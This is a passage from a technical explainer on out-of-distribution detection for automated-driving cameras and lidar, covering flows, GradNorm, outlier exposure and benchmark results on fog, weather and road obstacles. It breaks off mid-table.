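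Mixtures still build the cloud from oval pieces. A normalising flow can fit more complicated shapes. Picture the feature space as a rubber sheet with a dot for each training image. The flow is a function g that stretches and squeezes the sheet until the dots form a standard round Gaussian cloud, whose density has a simple formula. Stretching spreads the dots out, so the original density is the density in the round cloud multiplied by the amount of local stretching:

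p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) · |det J(f)|

The matrix J(f) contains the rate at which each output of g changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant, which is used in the change-of-variables formula, is the factor by which g scales a small volume around f.

If a feature follows a Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the function g(f) = 2(f − 5) turns it into a standard Gaussian and stretches distances by a factor of 2. At f = 5, g(f) = 0, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.399. The original density is therefore 0.399 × 2 = 0.798, twice as high because the original curve is half as wide.

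With 768 features, g has to be flexible, but it also has to be reversible and have a determinant that is quick to compute. Keser and colleagues used a design called Real-NVP, which builds g from many simple layers. Each layer splits the feature list into two parts, u and v, keeps u, and changes v:

v′ = v · exp(a(u)) + b(u)

Here a and b are small neural networks that output one scaling value and one shift for each entry of v. The layer is easy to reverse because u is still available to recompute a(u) and b(u). The logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the scaling values. Different layers change different parts of the list. Training adjusts a and b to raise the density at the training features, so the flow needs no labels or OOD examples.

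### Scores from gradients

For each weight in a network, a gradient shows how strongly some quantity would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses gradients to improve the weights. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) presents GradNorm, which computes a gradient for each new image without changing the weights.

The quantity is the gap between the network's softmax output and an even spread over all K classes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Huang and colleagues take its gradient for the weights of the last layer and add up the absolute values. They expect a large sum for familiar images, so the OOD score is the negative of the sum. The calculation simplifies to a product:

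s(x) = −(1/K) · U · V, with U = Σ_i |f_i| and V = Σ_k |1 − K·p_k|

U is the overall size of the features that enter the last layer, and V measures how far the probabilities p_k are from an even spread. With 19 classes, V is 0 for an even spread and 36 for complete certainty. If the network gives a tyre pixel a 97% probability of being road and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, V is 34.9. V therefore hardly distinguishes this error from a certain and correct answer, and GradNorm can catch it only if the tyre produces smaller features than a real road does.

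GradNorm belongs partly to the first family of detectors, because V measures label uncertainty. It relies on a side effect of training, which is that familiar inputs tend to produce larger features and more decisive outputs, rather than on a direct comparison with the training data. A vehicle therefore doesn't need to store training data, and the extra computation is negligible. Huang and colleagues found that the last layer gave better results than earlier layers or the whole network, and that detection got worse in the largest versions of the network they tested.

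### Features from a different network

Distances and densities depend on the features, which do not have to come from the perception model. Keser and colleagues' monitor uses features from vision foundation models, so it needs only the camera image and no access to the internals of the perception model, which a supplier may keep secret. A manufacturer could also replace the perception model without changing the monitor, as long as the training data stayed the same.

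A foundation model may also represent details that the perception model discards. A network trained to label vehicles can ignore anything that doesn't help it separate them from other classes. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) argues that classifiers therefore learn shortcuts instead of a full description of the training images. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a network to fill in hidden patches of images, which requires information about the whole picture, then applied the Mahalanobis distance to its features.

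The results on general photographs support pre-training by patch-filling, but learning to separate classes evidently also contributed a good deal to the features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC averaged 0.75 after patch-filling alone and 0.997 after two further rounds of training on labelled images.

A monitor with separate features may react to differences that don't matter to the perception model. For example, if the training images show towns with plaster façades and the car enters a town with red-brick houses, the monitor's features may change strongly while the perception model labels road, cars and people as accurately as before. The monitor can also miss differences that do matter to the perception model. If it shrinks a camera image from 2,048 to 224 pixels in width, a tyre 45 pixels across becomes about 5 pixels across, although the perception model may process it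 at full size.

The density model also has to suit the features, so the foundation model and the score have to be chosen together. Keser and colleagues found that a normalising flow separated obstacle scenes from ordinary ones much better than average similarity did when both used features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model that finds objects described in words.

### Training with outliers

All the methods so far can work without examples of OOD inputs. Outlier exposure uses such examples to change the perception model itself. During training, developers add images or objects from outside the known classes and reward the model for spreading its probability evenly over the known classes on them. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, becomes

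L = L_familiar + λ · L_outlier, with L_outlier = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k

where L_familiar is the usual penalty for wrong labels and λ sets the weight of the second term. With 19 classes, the outlier term is 2.94 for an even spread and 6.06 for an outlier that comes out as 97% road, so training pushes the model away from the confident answer. A related version rewards a high energy score on outliers. For street scenes, developers can paste objects from other photographs onto familiar roads and apply the outlier term only to the pasted pixels.

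Adding an "unknown" class is a more direct solution because it gives unfamiliar objects their own label. A model with 19 known classes gets a twentieth output, and developers label the outliers as "unknown". The softmax probability of this class can then serve as the OOD score. Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and uses an even spread of probability across them as the signal, but an even spread can also come from real ambiguity among known classes. With either method, the model has to generalise from the outliers it has seen to others that may look quite different.

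Collecting suitable outliers is difficult, so some methods synthesise them. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates them as features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian cloud to the features of each known class and draws artificial points from the thin outer parts of the clouds. The model then learns to give these points a different energy score from real features of the known classes. In the two-feature example above, (0, 1.5) would be a better artificial outlier than (3, 0) because it lies in a thinner part of the cloud.

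A more recent method, SynOOD, creates complete pictures meant to lie close to the boundary of the familiar data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a photograph labelled "panda". A language model that can process images lists other things in the picture, such as bamboo and a railing. An image generator gradually replaces the panda with these, while keeping the style and setting. After each round, an ordinary classifier computes an energy score for the new picture, and the method uses the gradient of this score to adjust the random noise the generator starts from.

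SynOOD then uses the synthetic pictures to fine-tune a detector built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on pairs of images and captions. The detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of "negative" labels, which are words for things outside those classes. It treats the image as familiar if the known names account for most of the total similarity. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested SynOOD on general photographs, not on driving data. A version for street scenes would have to generate images with several objects, of which perhaps only one is unfamiliar.

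Synthesis also relies on a definition of "near". In SynOOD, the classifier's energy score helps pick images near the boundary, so the training data may lack outliers that the classifier scores wrongly. Li, Chen and colleagues object more broadly that outlier exposure turns OOD detection into an ordinary choice between two known groups and so defeats its purpose. This objection is strongest when the training outliers resemble those in the test. A fairer test would use kinds of objects that developers left out of training.

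### Single objects and lidar

Developers can also compute the same scores for a single detected object. An object detector produces a feature list for each box it draws. Developers can collect these lists for all the cars in the training data, for example, and compare a new "car" with them by Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or a density model. The features of a horse-drawn carriage mislabelled as a car might lie far from those of all the training cars. The comparison ignores the rest of the street, so a small object counts as much as a large one.

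Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. A network for lidar data also computes features, for the whole scan or for each object, and the formulas above apply unchanged. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists Mahalanobis distances and normalising flows among the methods for lidar and for object detection in driving.

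A clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is harder to find in lidar data because the points are sparse, irregular and incomplete, and the same object looks different from each viewpoint. Because the laser beams spread out, a car 50 metres away returns about one twenty-fifth as many points as the same car at 10 metres. A detector could wrongly classify the distant car as unfamiliar unless the training data include cars at many distances.

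### Requirements and computing time

The table compares what the methods measure and what they require on the vehicle. All of them except GradNorm need the training data at least once, to fit or train the detector.

| Method | Question it answers | Training data on board | Access to the perception model | Examples of outliers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Can a network that learned from familiar images rebuild this one? | None | None | None | One more network |
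| Resynthesis | Does the scene still look the same when rebuilt from its labels? | None | Label map | None | Two more networks |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far is the image from the closest class, given the usual spread? | Means and covariance | Features | None | Small with few classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Are there enough similar training images? | Feature lists, or a sample of them | Features | None | A search |
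| Mixture or flow | How common are such features in the training data? | None beyond the fitted model | Features | None | Small for a mixture, another network for a flow |
| GradNorm | Are the features as large and the output as decisive as usual? | None | Last layer | None | Negligible |
| Outlier exposure or "unknown" class | Does the input resemble the training outliers more than the known classes? | None | Control over training | Real or synthetic | Almost none |

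With a foundation model, the need for the perception model's features disappears, but the vehicle has to run another large network.

Sun and colleagues measured the processing time per image for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. The network with a simple softmax score took 7.0 milliseconds. A nearest-neighbour search through the whole training set brought the total to 10.3 milliseconds, while searching 1% of it added no measurable time. The Mahalanobis score took 35.8 milliseconds in total. With 2,048 features, calculating that distance directly takes about 4.2 billion multiplications for 1,000 classes but only about 80 million for the 19 classes of a typical driving model, so the method should be much faster in driving.

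These figures are for one feature list per image. A detector that outlines a tyre needs a score for every pixel or small patch. The 2,975 Cityscapes training images contain about six billion pixels, so a nearest-neighbour detector for single pixels could store only a tiny fraction of them. It would also have to run up to two million searches per camera image.

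## How well do detectors notice changes in weather, light and place?

Changes in weather and light affect most of an image, so one score per image is enough to detect them. Keser and colleagues compared whole-image detectors on fog, rain, snow, night and lens flare. They built 95 detectors by combining 19 versions of four vision foundation models with five ways of scoring the features. The models were CLIP and Grounding DINO, trained on images combined with text or labels, and DINO and DINOv2, trained on images alone.

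The scoring methods include the average similarity, the similarity to the mean, the Gaussian mixture and the normalising flow described above. The fifth is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training features. With high scores for unfamiliar images, its formula is

s(x) = ρ − w · φ(f)

The function φ maps the features f into a higher-dimensional space, where w and ρ define a flat boundary between most of the training points and the origin. A setting ν between 0 and 1 controls the tolerance for training points on the origin's side. A new image on that side gets a positive score.

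To test the detectors on artificial weather, Keser and colleagues fitted them to the Cityscapes training images and set each threshold so that 95% of the validation images passed. FPR95 here is the share of altered images that also pass, so a detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

By design, each threshold also rejects 5% of the clear validation images, which is only about 25 of the 500 in Cityscapes. The false alarm rate on other clear days could be noticeably higher or lower.

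### Light and dense fog

Keser and colleagues label their two strengths of artificial fog 0.05 and 0.2. They don't define the scale, so the labels can't be converted into metres of visibility. "Light" and "dense" here mean only the weaker and the stronger fog. The table gives the share of images missed by detectors that used a normalising flow. The codes in brackets identify the version of each network.

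| Features | Light fog | Dense fog | Lens flare | Drops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 21% | 47% | 4% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52% | 9% | 33% | 0% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83% | 54% | 80% | 35% |

All four detectors missed far fewer images in dense fog than in light fog. The detector using Grounding DINO's features caught every image in dense fog but missed more than a third in light fog. The one using DINOv2's features was not much better than chance in light fog.

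In light fog, even the best combination in Keser and colleagues' main comparison missed 36% of the images, and five of the eight network versions missed more than half when used with a flow. These results do not support their conclusion that the method reliably detects distribution shifts, including "subtle covariate changes". The best combination's AUROC of 0.86 sounds better than a 36% miss rate, but both are calculated from the same scores.

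The scoring method mattered as much as the network. With the same Grounding DINO features, the flow missed 36% of the images in light fog, while the Gaussian mixture missed 79%, average similarity 85% and the support vector machine 86%. The features evidently contained information about the fog that the simpler methods could not extract.

The effect of patch size also depended on the score. ViT-B/8 and ViT-B/16 are versions of DINO that divide an image into patches 8 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. With a flow, ViT-B/8 missed 52% of the images in light fog and ViT-B/16 missed 74%. With a Gaussian mixture, both missed 72%.

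Fog usually appears in more than one successive image, so a vehicle could combine their scores. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm when at least three of five images exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses 36% of single foggy images would catch the fog in about 75% of groups of five, while false alarms in clear weather would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Lowering the threshold could then catch more of the fog. But successive images of one street look alike, so a detector that misses the fog in one will probably miss it in the next, and the real gain would be smaller.

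Artificial fog is also simpler than real fog. The formula that Sakaridis and colleagues used assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, whereas real fog drifts in banks, forms halos around lamps and leaves moisture on the road. The rendering also needs the distance to every point in the scene, and errors in those distances can leave traces that real fog would not. If the detectors were responding only to these traces, they should have caught the light fog too, because the same procedure produced it. But the traces may grow with the strength of the fog, so the detectors might not repeat their perfect dense-fog score on a real road.

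The flare images imitate a strong light shining into the lens. They are the closest match to glare in this experiment, but they come in only one strength. A low sun that washes out just part of the road could be much harder to detect, as light fog was.

### Real weather and wet roads

The ACDC dataset allows a better-controlled test of real conditions because it pairs each of its 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow with a clear-weather image of the same place. Keser and colleagues fitted the detectors for this test to ACDC's clear images, according to the supplement to an earlier version of their paper. The main text of the published version implies that they fitted them to Cityscapes here too, but the supplement specifies ACDC in both its list of datasets and its introduction to the detailed results.

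Cityscapes and ACDC images come from different cameras and places, so a detector given Cityscapes as the familiar data could flag ACDC images just by recognising the dataset. Using ACDC's own clear images as the familiar data prevents this. The table again shows the share of images missed when the detector uses a flow.

| Features | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 8% | 2% | 35% | 4% |
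| CLIP (RN50x64) | 4% | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 35% | 27% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 46% | 31% | 58% | 28% |

ACDC's validation set has only about 100 images for each condition, so one image changes a result by about one percentage point. A difference of a few points between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better. Rain images were more consistently difficult: with flows, they had the highest miss rate for seven of the eight network versions in the main comparison. For the eighth, CLIP (RN50x64), their miss rate was one point below the highest.

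The supplement describes the real rain images as mostly showing wet roads and residual moisture, with little active precipitation. The artificial rain images show drops on the lens, which distort parts of every image, while a wet street keeps its shapes and much of its contrast. Grounding DINO's miss rates of 35% and 0% therefore come from two different kinds of change and do not show how well artificial rain imitates real rain.

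Keser and colleagues suggest that the networks are more sensitive to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. Grounding DINO's rain results fit this explanation, but CLIP's other results do not. With CLIP (RN50x64), the flow missed 47% of images with flare, a camera effect, but only 3% of those with real snow. The size of the change in the picture may matter more than its source. Snow replaces the colour and texture of a whole street, whereas the wet road and light fog that Grounding DINO's detector often missed leave most of the picture recognisable.

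CLIP (RN50x64) with the one-class support vector machine did best on wet roads, missing only 14% of the images, but it missed 79% of those in light fog. The best detector for one slight change was therefore poor at noticing another, and a manufacturer would not know in advance which change its vehicles would meet.

The published results are also somewhat optimistic, because Keser and colleagues show the two versions of each network that performed best on the test images. A manufacturer has to choose a detector before the unfamiliar conditions occur, so its choice may do worse than the versions shown. It can't safely choose by size either. In real fog, a flow-based detector missed 24% of the images with the smallest version of DINOv2 and 59% with the much larger ViT-L/14 version.

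More elaborate scores can do worse than simple ones on night images. With another version of CLIP, RN50x4, average similarity missed 7% of the night images, the flow 34% and the Gaussian mixture 43%. However, average similarity was the worst of the three in light fog with Grounding DINO's features. A simple brightness measurement, like the one in Dario and colleagues' detector, should detect most night scenes without a neural network. Dusk is harder, and comparing day with night does not show how dark a street must become before the detector raises an alarm.

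Keser and colleagues note that DINOv2's training images included Cityscapes and ACDC, which were also used in the test. They take its weak results as evidence that the stronger networks did not succeed by memorising test images. That is reasonable, since Grounding DINO was not trained on these datasets. But earlier exposure could also have made DINOv2's features less sensitive to ACDC's weather, so its results may understate how well this type of network can do on new images.

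### Older detectors in dense fog

Keser and colleagues also tested seven older detectors that compute their scores from a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes. Besides the methods already described, these include ODIN, which applies temperature scaling and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax score, and DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the last layer. The table covers the dense fog and the drops on the lens.

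| Detector | AUROC in fog | Missed in fog | AUROC with drops | Missed with drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.98 | 6% | 0.99 | 0% |
| DICE | 0.69 | 92% | 0.77 | 80% |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 90% | 0.70 | 86% |
| Maximum logit | 0.63 | 95% | 0.62 | 97% |
| ODIN | 0.59 | 93% | 0.58 | 97% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.57 | 88% | 0.42 | 94% |
| Energy | 0.49 | 99% | 0.50 | 99% |

Six of the seven detectors missed at least 88% of the images in dense fog. Energy missed 99%, slightly worse than random scores would. These failures are more serious than those in light fog, because the same dense fog was easy to detect with Grounding DINO's features.

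GradNorm was the exception. It multiplies the size of the features by the decisiveness of the output. Entropy also measures decisiveness but missed 90% of the foggy images, so GradNorm's success probably comes mostly from the size of the features. Fog weakens edges and contrast, which could make the features smaller. GradNorm would be a low-compute fog detector if it also worked in light fog, but the comparison of older detectors included only dense fog.

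Nearest neighbours did badly with features from the segmentation model, even though the method compares images directly with the training data. With features from CLIP (RN50x64), even average similarity, a cruder comparison, missed only 30% of the images in dense fog. The segmentation model's features seem to contain less information about the fog, or to make it harder to distinguish from other differences between streets.

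However, a foundation model is not always necessary. ResNet-50, a common network design, exists both as a version of CLIP and as an ordinary classifier trained only on ImageNet. With a Gaussian mixture, the ImageNet version missed 28% of images in dense fog, while the CLIP version missed 47%. On images with drops on the lens, the figures were 23% and 43%.

In the published comparison for dense fog, the ImageNet version with a flow missed 25% and the CLIP version with a flow missed 53%. The 53% appears to be an error, because the detailed results in the earlier version by Keser and colleagues give that figure for the support vector machine and 23% for CLIP with a flow. At 23%, the two versions are about equal, so CLIP's much broader training data brought no clear advantage for detecting dense fog with this network design.

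The advantage was large for the Swin design. With a flow, the ImageNet version of SwinB missed 35% of the images in dense fog, while Grounding DINO's version missed none. Broader training may explain only part of this difference. Keser and colleagues also joined features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO, a step they describe for no other model, and the extra detail that earlier layers retain could have helped.

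Keser and colleagues trained autoencoders of four sizes only on familiar street scenes, from the Cityscapes dataset, and used their compressed codes as features. Every combination of autoencoder and score missed at least 81% of the images with drops on the lens. The experiment did not test reconstruction error, so it does not rule out a detector that compares the rebuilt image with the original.

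### New cities, countries and cameras

Testing for a new place is harder than testing for fog, because images from elsewhere usually also come from a different camera. Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes as the familiar data and tested on the Indian Driving Dataset, which covers urban, rural and highway scenes across India. With flows, six of the eight network versions missed none of the Indian images. The other two, both versions of DINO, missed 7% and 26%.

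Even DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), which had missed 83% of the images in light fog, missed none of the Indian ones. In its feature space, the Indian images must be much further from the clear German ones than the lightly fogged images are. This result is not enough to identify which differences separate the two datasets, because the Indian images contain different vehicles, road surfaces, buildings and vegetation, and also come from a different recording project with its own equipment.

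A detector that responded only to the camera would achieve the same perfect score. It would flag a familiar German street if the manufacturer fitted a new camera, and it might miss the change if the Cityscapes car drove through Delhi. To separate the effect of the camera from that of the place, researchers would have to use one camera in both countries or record the same streets with both cameras.

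The same problem affects the obstacle images in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which combine new objects with changes in weather and surroundings. With flows, seven of the eight network versions missed at most 1% of them. Keser and colleagues expected this, because an image that differs in both content and appearance lies further from the training data than an image that differs in only one. The different recordings may also have made these images easier to detect.

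The experiment treats a smaller move, to another city in the same region, as no change. Cordts and colleagues put each Cityscapes city entirely into one part of the dataset, so the validation images come from cities that are absent from the training images, and the threshold is set to accept 95% of them. This is sensible if the perception model works equally well in both groups of cities. However, the experiment covers only a new city of the same kind and a distant country, and not the many places in between, such as a neighbouring country with similar streets and different road markings.

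### Ageing sensors and dirty lenses

*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024) examines detectors under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur in scenarios modelled on automated driving. Every detector in the study showed weaknesses. Even altering single pixels, as happens when an image sensor degrades over time, could noticeably change how well the detectors performed.

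The size of a change in an image is a poor guide to its effect on a detector's score. A single failed pixel is about 0.00005% of a two-megapixel image and does not make a pedestrian any harder to see. Light fog changes almost every pixel, yet most of the detectors in the comparison by Keser and colleagues usually missed it.

A manufacturer would normally set the threshold with images from cameras in good condition. If ageing pixels shift the scores of ordinary scenes, the false alarm rate will drift from the intended 5%, even if the streets and weather stay the same. The manufacturer would then need to check the threshold throughout the camera's life, or include images from worn cameras when setting it.

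## How well do detectors notice unfamiliar objects on the road?

Most tests of how well detectors notice unfamiliar objects score each pixel or each object, because something like a lost tyre can cover too little of the image to affect a whole-image score. Pixel and object scores can lead to very different conclusions, because a detector that flags nearly all the obstacle pixels may still miss many small obstacles.

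### The test images

Several tests reuse the staged obstacles from *Lost and Found*. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that *Lost and Found* labels bicycles and children as anomalies, although bicycles and people are among the Cityscapes classes. Shoeb and colleagues use a filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,709 unfamiliar objects in 1,043 test images. Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, has new labels for some of the original images that include the surroundings. The old labels covered only the road and the obstacles, so a false alarm on a building did not count.

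Fishyscapes also has street images with artificial objects pasted into them. Shoeb and colleagues leave these out of their comparison because many detectors are trained on images with outliers pasted in the same way. Such a detector could score well on these images by recognising traces of the pasting and still miss a real tyre. The 2024 BRAVO challenge for segmentation models also uses synthetic objects.

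*SegmentMeIfYouCan* has an anomaly track, which covers objects of unknown classes anywhere in the scene, and an obstacle track, which covers every object on the road, whether or not its class is known. The obstacle track contains 388 objects of 31 kinds, some of them at night or in snow. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), all of them happen to lie outside the Cityscapes classes, so this track also tests how well detectors notice unfamiliar objects.

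| Test | Test images | Origin of the objects | Area that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | Staged on the road | Road |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Staged on the road | Whole scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Photographs from the internet | Whole scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | Staged on the road | Road |

The pixel scores are the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and FPR95, which here is the share of harmless pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the obstacle pixels. For the object score, evaluators group the flagged pixels into regions. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged regions, divided by their combined area, exceeds a set level. A flagged region is a false alarm if too little of it lies on an obstacle. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false alarms, the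 score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

If a detector finds 70 of 100 obstacles and raises 20 false alarms, its F1 score is 140/190, or 74%. Evaluators average this score over several overlap levels.

### Results per pixel and per object

Shoeb and colleagues collected the published results on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The table shows some of the best detectors and three that use only the uncertainty of an ordinary segmentation model. All figures are percentages.

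| Detector | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | NoKnown: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9 | 50.3 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
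| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |

RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses Mask2Former, a segmentation network that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. A region can belong to a known class or to an extra "void" class, so a pixel does not have to score highly for any known class. If q_k is the pixel's score for class k, the OOD score is

s = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

A pixel with a class score of 1 for road and 0 for everything else gets an anomaly score of −0.76. A tyre pixel with 0.05 for road and 0 for everything else gets −0.05, and this higher value makes it more suspicious. Softmax probabilities could not be used to show this difference because they always add up to 1.

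UEM and LR estimate a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a pixel's features are among training outliers with how common they are among the known classes, and flag the pixel if the ratio is high. UEM is a separate module, so it doesn't change the perception model's accuracy. PixOOD needs no training outliers. It models how the DINOv2 features of image patches vary within each known class and flags patches that don't fit.

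UEM detected unfamiliar objects better with DINOv2's features than with CLIP's. In the weather tests by Keser and colleagues, however, detectors using DINOv2's features were among the weakest. Both results would make sense if DINOv2's features change little with the weather, which would help a detector find a tyre on the road in sun or snow but make changes in the weather harder to detect. A manufacturer that wants to detect both unfamiliar objects and changes in the weather may need two sets of features.

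In Shoeb and colleagues' experiment with a DINOv2-based segmentation model, plain softmax entropy reached an AUPRC of 43% on the obstacle track and 37% on NoKnown. Outlier exposure, in which the model was trained with pasted objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, raised these figures to 82% and 85%. The NoKnown figure is slightly higher than that of any published method in their comparison. The training lowered the model's accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points.

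The three detectors that use only an ordinary model's uncertainty did badly. To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in the obstacle track, the ensemble had to flag 77% of the harmless road pixels as well, where random scores would have flagged 95%. Ensembles had the best-calibrated confidence in the tests of changed appearance, but that evidently doesn't make them good at finding obstacles.

The detectors' ranking depends on the metric. RbA has the highest AUPRC on the obstacle track, but LR's F1 is 21 points higher than RbA's. LR uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whole objects, so its flagged regions probably match the obstacles better. But on NoKnown, LR has an FPR95 of 100%. SAM outlines an object only if it receives a prompt for it, such as a point in the image. If obstacles without an outline made up more than 5% of the obstacle pixels and got the lowest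 possible score, LR could detect 95% of the obstacle pixels only by flagging every pixel in the images. That would explain why LR has both the best F1 and the worst FPR95 on the same set of images.

Results from one test also transfer poorly to another. RbA's FPR95 is about 280 times higher on NoKnown than on the obstacle track. A change of surroundings can't explain the gap, because RbA does better on the obstacle track, where the surroundings differ from Cityscapes.

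The F1 scores are also optimistic because, in the obstacle track, evaluators use the test labels to choose each detector's threshold. A manufacturer has few labelled examples of unknown objects with which to choose a threshold, and Shoeb and colleagues warn that some detectors work only within a narrow range.

### Small and distant objects

The area of an object in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object of width w at distance d appears 2,000·w/d pixels wide. A tyre lying flat on the road, 65 cm wide and 20 cm high, therefore appears about 26 pixels wide and 8 pixels high at 50 m, and about 13 by 4 pixels at 100 m.

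| Distance | Width × height in pixels | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 65 × 20 | 1,300 |
| 50 m | 26 × 8 | 208 |
| 100 m | 13 × 4 | 52 |
| 130 m | 10 × 3 | about 30 |

In a pixel score, one tyre at 20 m counts as much as 25 tyres at 100 m. But detecting the distant tyre matters more at high speed, because a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 129 m to stop if it reacts within one second and brakes at 7 m/s².

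The obstacle track counts only predicted regions of at least 50 pixels, so even a perfect outline of the tyre at 130 m would be ignored. Shoeb and colleagues object that finding such small objects is one of the main advantages of pixel-level detection. The rule also favours detectors with many small, scattered false alarms, because those are not counted either.

Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled the two tracks of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and the Fishyscapes images so that every object has its own outline and box. They count objects as small as 10 pixels in area. Their main score, average precision (AP) per object, weights every object equally, whatever its size. The evaluator ranks the predicted objects by confidence, computes the area under the precision-recall curve at ten overlap levels from 50% to 95%, and averages the results.

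| Detector | AP, Fishyscapes | AP, anomaly track | AP, obstacle track | Mean AP | Mean AP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
| U3HS | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

UGainS uses suspicious pixels from RbA as prompts for SAM. Mask2Anomaly also learns from outliers, while U3HS uses neither outliers nor a second network. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, Mask2Anomaly has a pixel-level AUPRC of 93% on the obstacle track, but its AP per object is 17% on a slightly larger version of the same track.

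Part of this gap comes from how strict AP is. If a detector outlines the tyre at 100 m with the right shape but one pixel too far right and one too low, the predicted and true outlines share 36 of the 68 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The prediction then fails at nine of the ten overlap levels, though a car could brake for the tyre just as well. The 50% level is fairer to distant objects, but even there Mask2Anomaly reaches an AP of only 28% on the obstacle track and UGainS 47%.

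### Objects beside the road

Two of the four tests score detectors only on the road area. This makes sense for checking whether a car's lane is clear, but it makes the task easier. The benchmark supplies the exact outline of the road, so the detector only has to find whatever inside it is not road. On a vehicle, another network has to locate the road first, and an error there could hide an obstacle. The restriction also excludes false alarms on shop fronts, trees and building sites from the score, along with real hazards such as a cow on the verge.

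UGainS had an AP of 27% on the obstacle track and 11% on the anomaly track, which covers the whole scene. The anomaly score is lower partly because of the larger area, but also because the track's pictures come from many different cameras and often show several unknown objects at once, such as a group of sheep that the detector has to separate into individual animals.

### Objects that receive no box

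An object-level monitor scores only the boxes that the perception model draws, so an obstacle the model misses gets no score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual benchmark for these monitors did not reveal this failure.

The older benchmark came with VOS, the method that synthesises outliers as features. Researchers train an object detector on a familiar dataset, either Pascal VOC (general photographs with 20 labelled classes) or BDD100K (driving images). They then run it on pictures from two other photo collections, COCO and OpenImages. These pictures are supposed to contain no object of a known class, so every box the detector draws on them counts as an error. AUROC measures how well the monitor separates these boxes from the boxes in familiar images.

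If an object detector draws no box around the camels in a picture, the camels do not affect the AUROC. Montoya and colleagues counted how often entire pictures were excluded from the AUROC in this way with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

| Training data | OpenImages pictures without a box | COCO pictures without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 27% | 36% |
| BDD100K | 59% | 45% |

The published scores for the driving dataset and OpenImages therefore came from only about 40% of the pictures. Montoya and colleagues also found 252 supposedly unfamiliar pictures in the benchmark that contained known classes, including 142 with dining tables and 106 with people or parts of people. When the object detector correctly labelled a table in one of these, the benchmark counted the label as an error.

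Montoya and colleagues removed such pictures, added new ones and sorted the result by similarity to the training classes. Near classes for Pascal VOC include zebras (similar to horses), foxes (similar to dogs) and laptops (similar to televisions). The remaining classes are far. The pictures for BDD100K form a single group, called "farther" because, measured by CLIP features, they are less similar to the driving images than the far pictures are to Pascal VOC. The new benchmark has 7,767 pictures.

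Each labelled unknown object has one of three outcomes. The system can draw a box around it and flag it as unknown, draw a box but accept it as a known class, or draw no box that overlaps it by at least 50%. On average, the monitors correctly flagged about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets, the average was about 3% for monitors that use the network's output, alone or combined with features, and about 9% for those that use only features.

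The results behind these averages differ greatly between object detectors. The table covers the COCO pictures and three combinations of object detector and score. GEN is a score similar to entropy. The last column is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Object detector and score | Set | Flagged as unknown | Taken for a known class | No box |
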